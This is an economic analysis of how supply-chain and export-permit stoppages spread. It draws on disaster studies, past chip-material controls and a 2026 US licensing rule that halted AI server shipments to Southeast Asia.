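Here λ is the industry's sales divided by GDP. If an industry with sales worth 4 percent of GDP becomes 10 percent less productive, the economy loses about 0.4 percent of its output. The theorem implies that we can calculate this loss from sales without knowing who supplies whom.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, explain why this can go badly wrong. In the United States, Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4 percent of GDP, so by Hulten's theorem an equal shock to either would do equal damage. Few people would expect that. The theorem is exact only for very small shocks. In a large one, the price of something essential rises so far that buyers spend a bigger share of their income on it, and λ itself goes up. A better approximation uses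 the average of the shares before and after:

percentage change in output ≈ ½ × (λ before + λ after) × percentage change in productivity

For the oil shocks of the 1970s, the simple version gives a loss of 0.23 percent of world output and the corrected version gives 0.61 percent. A gap that large implies that oil's share roughly quadrupled.

How much λ rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily buyers can replace one input with another. At σ = 1, spending shares stay constant and Hulten's approximation holds even for large shocks. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) summarizes the correction to this approximation as proportional to 1 − σ, so it grows as substitution gets harder. Baqaee and Farhi add that firms within an industry can usually replace one another but whole industries can't, so the correction makes shocks to an industry worse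 and shocks to a single firm milder. For AI chips, this suggests that losing one of nine server makers would do less harm than its sales imply, while losing high-bandwidth memory would do far more.

Even the corrected formula assumes that prices rise until supply meets demand. Elliott and Jackson argue that in the first weeks or months this doesn't happen. A car that lacks a cheap chip doesn't become slightly more expensive to build. It stays unfinished in the factory, and so do all the others that need the same chip. They put the long-run and short-run losses side by side:

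long-run loss ≈ share lost × amount spent on the input

short-run loss ≤ share lost × value of all final goods that need the input

In their example, the world spends $500 billion a year on integrated circuits and makes $5 trillion of goods that contain them. Losing 5 percent of the circuits costs about $25 billion in the long run and up to $250 billion in the short run. The short-run loss is smaller if manufacturers buy from several sources or if rivals in an industry use different technologies.

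AI racks come close to that limit because they need processors, memory and packaging in nearly fixed proportions. If memory makes up a fifth of the cost of a rack (again an assumed figure), a 10 percent drop in the efficiency of making memory raises the cost of a rack by 2 percent in the long run, but a sudden 10 percent shortage of memory could mean 10 percent fewer racks. The proportions can change somewhat, as the switch to shorter memory stacks showed, but that kind of redesign takes time, so it softens a long stoppage more than a sudden one.

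### Evidence from storms and an earthquake

Natural disasters let economists test these ideas, because they hit some suppliers and spare others for reasons unrelated to business. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied major disasters in the United States from 1978 to 2013. Listed American companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales, so Barrot and Sauvagnat could link suppliers to 2,051 customers. They compared customers that had a disaster-hit supplier to customers that did not.

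The suppliers' sales growth fell by 3 to 5 percentage points in each of the three quarters after a disaster. Their customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 points, with the largest drop about a year after the disaster. That is a large effect for suppliers that accounted for only about 2.5 percent of what their customers spent on producing goods. Customers lost $2.40 in sales for every dollar the suppliers lost. Customers' sales didn't later rise above their old path, so they had lost that business for good.

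Almost all of this effect came from suppliers whose products were hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat identified these "specific" suppliers by three measures: whether they made differentiated goods, how much they spent on research, and how many patents they held. When a disaster hit a specific supplier, the customer's growth fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. When it hit any other supplier, the effect was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. HBM and advanced packaging are about as specific as inputs can be by all three measures, so the 3-to-5-point range is the better guide for AI chips, and it may well be too low.

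Growth at the customers' other suppliers also fell, by 3.8 percentage points, although no disaster had hit them. A customer that lacks one part and can't finish its product buys less of the others. The same would happen to makers of pumps and power supplies if an assembly plant stopped building racks. But when a freeze only blocks shipments to one destination, other plants still need pumps, and a tight market makes it easier for these suppliers to find other buyers than it was for most of the firms in the study.

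A much larger disaster struck Japan in March 2011, when an earthquake and the tsunami and nuclear accident that followed devastated four prefectures that produced 4.6 percent of the country's output. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced how far the damage spread using a credit agency's records of who bought from whom, which covered about half of all Japanese firms. They left out firms with headquarters in the four prefectures, compared the rest by their distance from the disaster in the supply network, and used firms at least five links away as the comparison group.

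| Relation to firms in the disaster area | Change in sales growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Customers | −3.8 |
| Customers' customers | −2.8 |
| Suppliers | −3.1 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | −2.1 |

Companies four links away still lost 2.1 points downstream and 1.0 upstream. The effects also appeared in western Japan, which has a separate electricity grid and had no power cuts, so blackouts can't explain them. Some of the measured effect may come from companies with headquarters elsewhere but factories in the disaster area. But among firms with only one plant, direct customers and direct suppliers each lost 2.3 points.

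The four prefectures' lost growth, weighted by their size, accounts for about 0.1 percentage points of national growth. Carvalho and colleagues fitted a model to the same data and estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 points in the following year. When the model leaves out supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the estimated loss is 0.21 points, so those links more than doubled the damage.

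Firms coped much better when they had more time to adjust. Carvalho and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.18 between different suppliers' inputs over one year, meaning that firms could replace them to a modest degree. A study of American subsidiaries of Japanese companies within a few months of the earthquake found values between 0.20 and 0.62, meaning that firms could replace very little. A study of Indian factories over seven years found values from 4.7 to 8. The three studies define inputs differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the estimates rise with the length of time studied, as one would expect. Replacing a supplier probably takes longer for AI chips. A year was enough for many Japanese firms to find another supplier, but a chip designer would need longer to leave TSMC.

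A freeze is also milder than an earthquake in some ways. It doesn't destroy machines, so deliveries can resume as soon as officials and companies agree, and the delayed goods are still there. And since AI chips last for years, a gap in deliveries reduces the total in use by much less than it reduces new installations. Suppose 5,000 racks are running worldwide when the assembly node in the model closes. Eight weeks later, 5,240 are running instead of 5,800. Deliveries have fallen by 70 percent, but the world has only about 10 percent less compute than it would have had. This doesn't help a young cloud provider that has nothing installed yet.

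The disaster studies are therefore good evidence that stoppages spread both up and down the supply chain from the firms they hit, and that they spread furthest through parts with no substitute. Their estimates can't be applied to AI chips, because neither study covers a case in which sellers immediately redirect the blocked goods to a long queue of other buyers. That is the most likely outcome when a freeze closes a single destination.

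### How fear of a shortage inflates orders

Suppliers see orders, which can rise even when nobody needs more chips. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives the standard explanation of the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more than sales and the swings grow at each step up the chain. The paper also shows that sensible buyers produce this effect even without panic or error.

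One cause is rationing. Suppose a supplier has 80 racks and five customers who each need 20, and it divides the racks in proportion to orders. If each customer orders what it needs, each gets 16. A customer that orders 30 instead gets about 22, and the others get 14 or 15. The others notice and order 30 as well, so each is back to 16, but the supplier now has orders for 150 racks when its customers need 100. Once it can deliver 100, customers may cancel a third of their orders.

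Long lead times add to the distortion. In the model of Lee and colleagues, a retailer treats a rise in sales partly as news about the future, so it orders enough to replace what it sold plus some more:

order = latest sales + a × (latest sales − previous sales)

The factor *a* increases with the lead time, because the retailer has to plan for demand until the goods arrive. Suppose half of any change in sales normally carries over into the next period, and sales rise from 100 to 110. With no lead time, *a* is 0.5 and the retailer orders 115. With a lead time of four periods, *a* is 0.97 and it orders almost 120. Its supplier then sees a jump almost twice as large as the real one and may exaggerate it again in its own orders. With lead times like Nvidia's, a few frightened buyers could distort the chip industry's forecasts for a long time.

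For two decades this account of rationing rested on theory and anecdotes. Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, then found it in the records of a Chinese supermarket chain, where one warehouse served 73 large stores. Staff who placed orders could see the warehouse's remaining stock. When its stock of a product was in the lowest tenth of its usual range, the chance that a store ordered the product on a given day rose from 9.6 to 12.8 percent. The warehouse filled orders in sequence, so a store gained by ordering before the others rather than by inflating its order. Bray and colleagues compare the result to a bank run. These runs increased their measures of the bullwhip effect by 6 to 19 percent.

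Those percentages describe groceries that arrive the next day, so they don't apply to racks that take a year, but buyers would probably behave similarly. Customers in TSMC's queue also benefit from ordering early, even if they don't benefit from ordering too much. A freeze would strengthen the temptation to order early, because buyers in countries that might be next have a reason to take delivery while they still can. This stockpiling would raise shipments just before a freeze and lower them afterward, so an analyst who compared the two periods would overestimate the freeze's effect.

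The chip industry already uses two of the remedies that Lee and colleagues recommend. Memory makers limit cancellations with take-or-pay contracts, and TSMC checks its customers' data centers, which helps it estimate real demand instead of relying on orders alone. These practices should keep double ordering below what the model would otherwise predict, at least among large customers with contracts.

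Another remedy that Lee and colleagues suggest would work badly after a freeze. They propose allocating scarce goods according to each buyer's past purchases, as General Motors did with its dealers, so that buyers gain nothing by inflating their orders. But a cloud provider that the freeze has cut off for eight weeks has no recent purchases. Under that rule, its share would go to the buyers who received the racks meant for it, and it would be served last when exports resumed.

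## What earlier permit stoppages did to chip supply

Past permit stoppages are a better guide to the effects of an approval freeze than storms and earthquakes are. Since 2019, governments have interrupted exports of chips, chip materials and chipmaking machines several times by withholding or withdrawing permits. One interruption stopped car plants within weeks, although the missing parts often cost only a few cents each. Another left South Korea's chip industry, which produces about a fifth of the country's exports, dependent on case-by-case approvals from the Japanese government, but it had no clear effect on the industry's output.

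### Japan's chemicals for South Korean chip factories

On July 1, 2019, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced tighter controls on sales of three materials to South Korea, effective three days later. Chip factories need two of them: photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, and hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers. The third, fluorinated polyimide, goes mainly into displays. Exporters could previously get bulk licenses that lasted up to three years. Now they had to apply separately for each export, as the accounting firm EY (2019) explained. METI said South Korea had handled sensitive goods improperly. News reports linked the move to a South Korean court ruling that ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labor.

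Japan never announced a ban, but according to Haggard and Kim (2020) in *Disrupting Supply Chains*, it approved the first photoresist exports only in August, resumed approvals for fluorinated polyimide in September, and effectively blocked liquid hydrogen fluoride until mid-November, more than four months after the rule took effect.

Korean customs data show three different reactions. The table gives imports from Japan as a percentage of their monthly average in the 18 months before the announcement. It comes from Kim (2024; a different Kim), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*.

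| Material | Japan's share of imports before | July 2019 | July–December 2019 | July 2019–December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 94% | 192 | 99 | 110 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 45% | 109 | 85 | 83 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 43% | 17 | 8 | 12 |

Photoresist buyers depended on Japan almost completely, so they stockpiled and then bought much less in the autumn. Hydrogen fluoride buyers already had other suppliers and moved to them. In Kim's model, buyers can either stockpile or switch suppliers, and Japan's initial share of the supply is enough to predict most of this pattern.

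Kim attributes the whole fall in hydrogen fluoride imports to buyers' choices, because in his account Japan enforced no restrictions. That is hard to reconcile with the four-month block on the liquid form. The block probably explains much of the drop in 2019, but it can't explain why imports stayed low after approvals resumed. Kim's averages imply that imports in 2020 were only about 14 percent of their old level. Most of the business never came back, much as Chinese orders for Nvidia's H20 did not recover after licensing resumed.

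South Korean factories found other sources of hydrogen fluoride. In *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, Makioka and Zhang (2024) compared Japan's sales of the controlled materials to South Korea with its sales of related products and its sales to other countries. They estimate that Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 96.8 percent in the third quarter of 2019. South Korea's total imports of the chemical changed little because it bought more from Taiwan and the United States. Kim used a narrower customs category and found that imports from China also fell, by about 35 percent, which means South Korean producers accounted for more of the recovery. One of them, Soulbrain, began making its own very pure hydrogen fluoride.

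Some of the new supply may still have been Japanese. In an earlier version of their study, Makioka and Zhang (2023) estimated that Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose by 94.6 percent, and said part of the increase may have gone on to South Korea.

Samsung rerouted its photoresist purchases in a similar way. The controls covered only a few types, mainly the kind used with EUV machines, which made up less than 1 percent of the customs category by weight but cost $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram. Samsung bought six to ten months' supply from a Belgian company partly owned by JSR, a Japanese chemical maker. The value of photoresist imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold. The switch changed which government could stop the shipments, but Samsung still relied on a Japanese company's technology.

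The effect on chip production was too small to measure. South Korea's chip exports dipped in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory was already weak, and Makioka and Zhang call the result inconclusive. Haggard and Kim found no statistically significant change in chip companies' profitability between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019. But the slump in memory alone should have reduced profits, so a test that detected no change would probably also have missed a modest effect from the controls. A year after the announcement, Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported* reported that hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan had fallen 87 percent without serious harm to production.

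The slump also helped South Korea, because factories with weak orders use less hydrogen fluoride and can more easily test a new supplier's product. The same controls might have done much more damage during a boom.

Makioka and Zhang estimate that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment fell by 98.6 percent from the Netherlands and 97.4 percent from Germany in the third quarter of 2019. They suggest that companies put off buying machines because they might not have the chemicals to run them. But memory makers also delay equipment purchases when memory prices are falling, and Makioka and Zhang can't fully separate the two causes.

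The harm extended to Japan, where shares in two hydrogen fluoride makers, Morita and Stella Chemifa, fell by 20 and 16 percent in about six weeks, although Makioka and Zhang found no drop in the country's total output of the chemical. South Korea more than doubled its budget for domestic materials and components, to 2.1 trillion won in 2020, and the American company DuPont decided to make photoresist there.

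METI began to relax the controls in December 2019, when it allowed bulk licenses for some photoresist. In March 2023, after the two countries' leaders had met, it restored bulk licenses for all three materials through its *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice on the Operation* (2023). The license requirement had lasted almost four years, about ten times as long as the interruption in approvals.

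### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China used the same tool in August 2023, when it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium. Gallium goes into specialized chips for radio equipment and power supplies, and germanium into infrared lenses and optical fiber. China produced over 95 percent of the world's gallium and about 60 percent of its germanium, according to Nurmamat in *China's gallium and germanium exports tumble*.

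China's exports of gallium and germanium stopped at once while exporters waited for permits. Reuters reported that China exported no wrought gallium in August or September. Its exports of wrought germanium jumped to 8.63 metric tons in July, as buyers hurried to beat the rule, then fell to zero in August and one kilogram in September. Unsold gallium built up in China and helped push its price there down by 9 percent in August, according to *China exported no germanium, gallium in Aug after export curbs*.

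China's gallium exports recovered quickly, from 0.25 tons in October to 1.53 in November and 7.3 in December, close to the 2022 average of 7.9 tons a month, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's gallium export volume for December hit highest level since July*. From August through November, China exported about 6 percent of the usual amount. In September, an outsider could not have told this licensing delay from a ban.

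Germanium exports recovered less well. From January to May 2024 they were still 55 percent below a year earlier, and the price in Rotterdam had risen 56 percent in the year after the announcement, according to Fastmarkets' *Markets largely adjusted to China's germanium, gallium, graphite export controls one year*. Most of that rise came in 2024, long after the first shock, and was partly due to strong demand from makers of infrared equipment.

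American buyers faced a longer stoppage than others. China formally banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States in December 2024, apparently in retaliation for new American controls on chip technology. Chinese customs records had already shown no direct shipments to the United States since licensing began. One European trader told Fastmarkets that China had "just officialized something that they were already doing", and European prices barely moved. Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls* shows that a stoppage can begin long before it is announced, since the legal ban came 16 months after direct shipments stopped.

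China's export ban raised the price of gallium without cutting the yearly supply to American plants. According to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Gallium* (2025), American imports of gallium metal fell only 4 percent in 2024. In 2025, when the ban was in force for most of the year, imports more than doubled and their average price rose 30 percent to about $580 a kilogram, according to the Survey's *Gallium* (2026). Some of the metal may have come from China indirectly, since other countries refine and resell it. Buyers may also have been building up stocks.

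In April 2025 China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths, including samarium, terbium and dysprosium, and for materials containing them. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (2026) lists these materials as alloys, compounds, metals and oxides. Manufacturers use the seven elements to make strong magnets for electric motors, hard drives and factory machinery. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, then paused them a month later under a trade truce with the United States. The pause doesn't cover the April license requirement.

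China has extended both sets of suspensions for short periods. On November 9, 2026, it extended the pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it extended the suspension of the American gallium and germanium ban to January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Exporters still need licenses for both metals, and China still forbids sales to the American military. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), noted that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff deal.

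These dates give buyers only a little certainty. A company whose order takes three months to arrive can't know when ordering whether China will still let the shipment leave, so it has a reason to hold extra stock even while trade is normal.

### The Dutch revocation of ASML's license

The Dutch case involved a few very expensive machines. On January 1, 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a license to ship two models of lithography machine in 2023. The machines use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology than EUV, and cost €80 million to €90 million each. DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) reports that a formal ban on exporting them to China was already due to take effect that day, and cites a Bloomberg report that the Dutch acted under American pressure.

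The revocation therefore only brought forward an expected cutoff. ASML said it affected a small number of customers in China and would not materially change the company's 2023 results. Those customers could not easily buy an equivalent machine elsewhere. They could still order some older ASML models, although US rules limited which of these advanced factories could buy. In September 2024 the Dutch government replaced the United States as the licensing authority for two of these older models.

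No chip factory had to stop, because factories kept using the machines they had. The loss would show up later as capacity they never added, so company results for 2023 could not have shown it even if it was large. The ban's date also gave Chinese buyers a reason to take delivery early.

### Nexperia's chips and the car plants

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, Wingtech. It makes simple components, such as diodes and transistors, that carmakers use throughout a vehicle. According to the German broadcaster DW, Nexperia produces them in Europe, sends them to China for finishing and ships them back to European customers. Its supply therefore depended on both the Dutch and Chinese governments, although most of its customers were in neither country.

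In late September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions on Wingtech to the company's subsidiaries. On September 30 the Dutch government froze Nexperia's assets and management, and on October 4 China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Caixin Global's *China Netherlands tussle over Nexperia threatens global auto supply chain* (2025) gives this sequence. Honda halved output at its plant in Ontario on October 27, 23 days after the export block. It planned to shut the plant on October 30 and reopen at half capacity a week later.

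Honda also stopped production at its factory in Celaya, Mexico, which had built more than 190,000 cars the year before (Saha, 2025, *Honda halts Mexico car production*). Each week of closure meant about 3,700 fewer cars.

Carmakers had prepared for a shortage like this by holding larger stocks since the chip shortages of the pandemic, according to Bloomberg's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025). Other companies make similar components, but Bloomberg's sources said switching could take carmakers and their suppliers months. Even a part that costs a few cents needs qualifying if it goes into, say, a braking system.

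China said on November 1 that it would exempt some shipments, four weeks after the block began and two days after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. Deliveries did not return to normal, because Nexperia's head office had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, which it accused of refusing to pay. A government license could therefore no longer restore supply by itself. The head office also said it could not guarantee the quality of chips the plant had delivered since October 13. Automotive Report's *A crisis at chipmaker Nexperia sent automakers scrambling* covers the political dispute, and a report carried by LexisNexis describes the dispute within the company. Honda later planned temporary shutdowns in Japan and China as well, according to 3DTested's *Honda to temporarily shut down factories in China and Japan*.

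### Why the damage differed

A factory loses output when its stock of a part runs out before either the old supply or a replacement arrives. Let *L* be the length of the stoppage in weeks, *R* the time it takes to bring in a replacement, and *S* the number of weeks the stock lasts:

weeks of lost output ≈ min(L, R) − S, or zero if S is larger

A plant with three weeks of stock would lose four weeks of output in a seven-week stoppage if switching suppliers takes 20 weeks. It would lose none if it had eight weeks of stock or could switch suppliers in three weeks. Honda's position in October 2025 was close to the first example. South Korea's chipmakers went more than four months without Japanese liquid hydrogen fluoride, but replacements evidently arrived before they ran out.

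| Case | Stock | Second source | Value of the blocked goods | End date known to buyers | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | enough to cover the switch | Taiwan, United States, South Korean firms | about $73 million a year | no | no clear loss of chip output |
| Photoresist, 2019 | buyers stockpiled | Japanese-linked maker in Belgium | $3,500 or more a kilogram for the EUV type | no | no clear loss of chip output |
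| Gallium and germanium, from 2023 | some early buying | resale and refining in other countries | $57 million of Chinese exports in 2023 | no, until the suspensions | higher prices |
| ASML machines, around 2024 | installed machines keep running | older ASML models | €80–90 million each | yes, a lasting ban | less capacity later |
| Nexperia chips, 2025 | about three weeks at Honda | rivals exist, but approval takes months | often a few cents a part | no | car plants stopped |

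A permit stoppage can disrupt supply even when the restricted goods are cheap. All the gallium that China exported in 2023 was worth $8.47 million, about a tenth of the price of one of the ASML machines. A low price may even make a stoppage more dangerous, because managers pay little attention to a part that costs a few cents and may not know which country finishes it. But extra stock of such a part is also cheap. If a car contains $20 of Nexperia components (an assumed figure), a plant that builds 3,700 cars a week could hold three more months of them for about $1 million. Few companies can afford to stockpile finished AI servers in the same way.

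The lack of an end date also did harm indirectly, because a buyer that expects a stoppage to end next week has little reason to pay for testing a new supplier. *R* therefore starts late. South Korean companies assumed the worst and switched suppliers early, and their government paid for part of the work. ASML's customers had the fewest alternatives, but they could plan around the ban because they knew when it would begin and that it would last.

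These cases are too few to measure how much each condition matters, and stock levels are mostly guesswork because companies rarely publish them. Comparing hydrogen fluoride with Nexperia is still useful, because both cases involved cheap goods, a sudden rule and no end date, and they differed most in how long buyers needed to replace the goods.

AI chips are in a worse position than hydrogen fluoride was in 2019, when producers in several countries had enough capacity to replace Japan's exports. By late 2026, memory makers had promised most of their output, so if a company lost its supply of high-bandwidth memory, other makers would have little left to sell it. With so little spare capacity, making up the shortfall would be slow.

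AI chips look more like photoresist in their dependence on one source, but Samsung's workaround probably wouldn't work for them. Japan's license requirement applied to goods leaving Japan, so a Belgian plant could still sell the same material. The US foreign direct product rule would still apply to AI chips made in Belgium, so moving production out of Taiwan would not remove the need for a license.

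The ASML case is the closest match for a data center whose chip deliveries have stopped, since the operator keeps its existing output but can't grow. Delays matter sooner for AI chips than for lithography machines, though, because new chips appear every year and a developer may want them for a training run that starts within months.

A missing one-dollar part can hold up a server rack worth millions, just as it can stop a Honda plant. Each rack contains thousands of small components besides its processors, including the power regulators that were already scarce in 2026. A government that wanted to slow AI development elsewhere, or simply to retaliate, could restrict exports of these components even if it did not control the processors.

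A stoppage costs the seller far more for finished AI chips than for any of the cheap materials. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter when the license requirement began were worth more than 500 times China's gallium exports in all of 2023. China could hold back gallium for months at almost no cost to its own economy. An American freeze on AI chips puts far more export revenue at risk, so the seller has a strong reason to press for licenses or find other buyers.

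## The shipment halts of November and December 2026

On November 19, 2026, a new US licensing rule for AI chips took effect in five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia. Within a week, Dell and Supermicro had told customers in those four countries that Nvidia would not let their servers ship. In early December, news reports described a wider halt at server makers in Taiwan, but two of the named companies denied it. The law accounts for most of the Southeast Asian halt. Any halt in Taiwan was largely Nvidia's own decision and probably much smaller than first reported.

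### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dated its announcement of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) November 15 and filed the text the next day. Companies then had three days to read its 132 pages before the rule became binding. Japan gave South Korean chipmakers just as little warning in 2019. The BIS rule is an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Agencies often reserve this form for emergencies (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are open until January 19, 2027, and BIS can still change the text afterward.

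BIS issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) BIS officials still have to interpret the rule and handle the applications, which may be one reason exporters complained a week later that they had no guidance on how to apply. Jensen Huang had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive days before the rule came out, after reports about his relationships with employees and with a business associate at the chip importer Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal.

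A seller now needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted to forbidden users. The requirement also covers transfers inside each country, so a distributor in Singapore needs a license even to sell existing stock to a Singaporean buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

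Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this license requirement if the seller reports the transaction. Microsoft could therefore receive racks in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian, Japanese or British cloud company there could not.

### Data centers with Chinese customers

Until November, a Chinese company could legally rent abroad the chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule attaches a condition to the hardware rather than simply reversing that position.

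Under this condition, a seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The condition applies to data centers anywhere in the world, including those with American owners. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

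The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed that BIS already uses:

chips needed to reach the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. Nvidia advertises its current system of 1,152 Rubin GPUs at 60 exaflops, or about 52,000 trillion operations a second for each GPU. If those are 4-bit operations, each GPU has a TPP of about 208,000, and 58 of them reach the limit. A single Rubin rack holds 72, so it would exceed the limit.

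An operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work across several sites, because the rule adds together data centers that share work over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The condition also continues to apply after the chips are delivered. If a data center buys them for local customers and later rents a large share to a Chinese company, the operator then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export.

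BIS reviews these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer, because it considers them less of a security threat. This exemption may be hard to use, because the same GPUs can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and a seller has to judge in advance which the customer will do.

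The table applies the two requirements to some typical buyers. It combines the text of the rule with a summary by Taiwan's Central News Agency, reproduced in *輝達暫停出貨最新進展* (2026) by the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒. "Large Chinese customers" means Chinese companies that together rent more than the threshold for anything other than recommender systems.

| Buyer of the chips | License needed since November 19 |
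|---|---|
| Any company, for use in the United States | none |
| American cloud company in Malaysia, no large Chinese customers | none, but the seller must report the sale |
| American cloud company in Malaysia, large Chinese customers | for the use |
| Malaysian cloud company in Malaysia, no large Chinese customers | for the destination |
| Malaysian cloud company in Malaysia, large Chinese customers | for the destination and the use |
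| Japanese cloud company in Japan, no large Chinese customers | none |
| Japanese cloud company in Japan, large Chinese customers | for the use |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | for the buyer's headquarters, as before, and now also for the destination |

The rule also affects factories. BIS has removed some of the ways fabs and packaging companies could show that an advanced processor is not a controlled AI chip when its designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country that needs a license. It has kept a license exception for manufacturing advanced chips and servers, which may spare some assembly plants in the five countries, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand if their factories build servers for customers elsewhere.

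### The 90 days for existing providers

A data center that was already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19. According to Johnson's article, the 90 days apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but the text of the rule doesn't give them that period. A seller that relied on the article and kept delivering to Malaysian customers through the winter would have been breaking the law from the first day.

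Operators must have the license by February 17. If BIS takes 62 days to process an application, its average in 2025, they had to apply by December 17. If waits are as long as those exporters reported to CSIS, many will miss the deadline even if they applied immediately.

It is less clear what happens to them then. BIS warns in the rule that they will "face future export restrictions", which threatens their next delivery but does not require them to switch off the machines they have. A provider in Singapore could apply and hope for approval, cut its Chinese business to below the threshold, or keep its Chinese customers and accept that it may never receive another Nvidia chip. Few providers could choose the last option for long, because a new generation of chips comes out every year. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes "contestable" statements in the rule about whether earlier deals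 of this kind were legal, so some operators may worry about deals they have already made.

One provider, Bitdeer AI Cloud, reacted within three weeks. It blocked internet traffic from the arms-embargoed countries and strengthened its identity checks on all customers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026). Blocking by internet address fits the rule poorly because the rule depends on where a customer's parent company is based. The block would miss a Chinese company's office in Singapore but stop a French tourist in Shanghai. The identity checks are closer to what BIS asks for.

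### Orders for Southeast Asia stop

On November 26, a week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro had told their customers about the halt. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) reported the same day that nobody knew whether the halt was temporary. According to EconoTimes, the orders were on hold while Nvidia and its partners worked out how to apply the rule.

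Nvidia had little to decide for most buyers, although headlines presented the halt as its decision. From November 19, a rack for a Malaysian-owned cloud company needed an export license that in practice it had not needed the day before. No seller was likely to have a license within a week. If BIS referred an application filed on November 19 to the other departments on schedule, and they used their full 30 days, the review would last until December 28. At the 2025 average processing time, it would last until January 20.

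Some shipments could lawfully continue. Morrison Foerster describes a 30-day grace period for goods that were already on their way on November 19 and met certain conditions. American companies' orders could also ship once the seller had set up the required reporting. If Nvidia held these shipments too, it did more than the law required. Whether it did is unclear, because accounts of the halt mention buyers in the four countries but not who owns them. A seller might well stop all shipments for a week or two while its lawyers work out which orders can go ahead.

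Nvidia doesn't build or own most of these servers, yet Dell and Supermicro evidently did as it asked. They had their own legal reasons, because the rule binds whoever exports the server. They also depend on Nvidia for their next allocation of GPUs, and in a market this tight neither could risk losing its place in the queue. Reports of the hold didn't mention Brazil, although sales there need the same license. Perhaps Nvidia had few orders for Brazil that were ready to ship.

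### The loan for Aolani

Lenders reacted to the stoppage soon after it affected customers, and reportedly stopped about $500 million of credit for Aolani, a cloud company with a data center project for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

The rule doesn't forbid such a loan, but it removes much of the reason to make one. ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing, so chips for the project need a license unless they stay below the threshold or only run recommender systems. A single Rubin rack exceeds the threshold, and $500 million would pay for 125 racks at $4 million each, the building cost assumed in an earlier example. If the site is in one of the five countries and Aolani has no American parent, the chips also need a license because of their destination.

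ByteDance also seems to be the kind of customer that the recommender exemption describes, since TikTok depends on recommending videos. But a lender can't easily treat the exemption as security, because it would have to be sure that ByteDance would run nothing else on the machines for the life of the loan and that BIS would agree that the exemption applied. Even then, the exemption removes only the license requirement for the use. A bank can resume lending if BIS grants the licenses, but the project may have failed by then.

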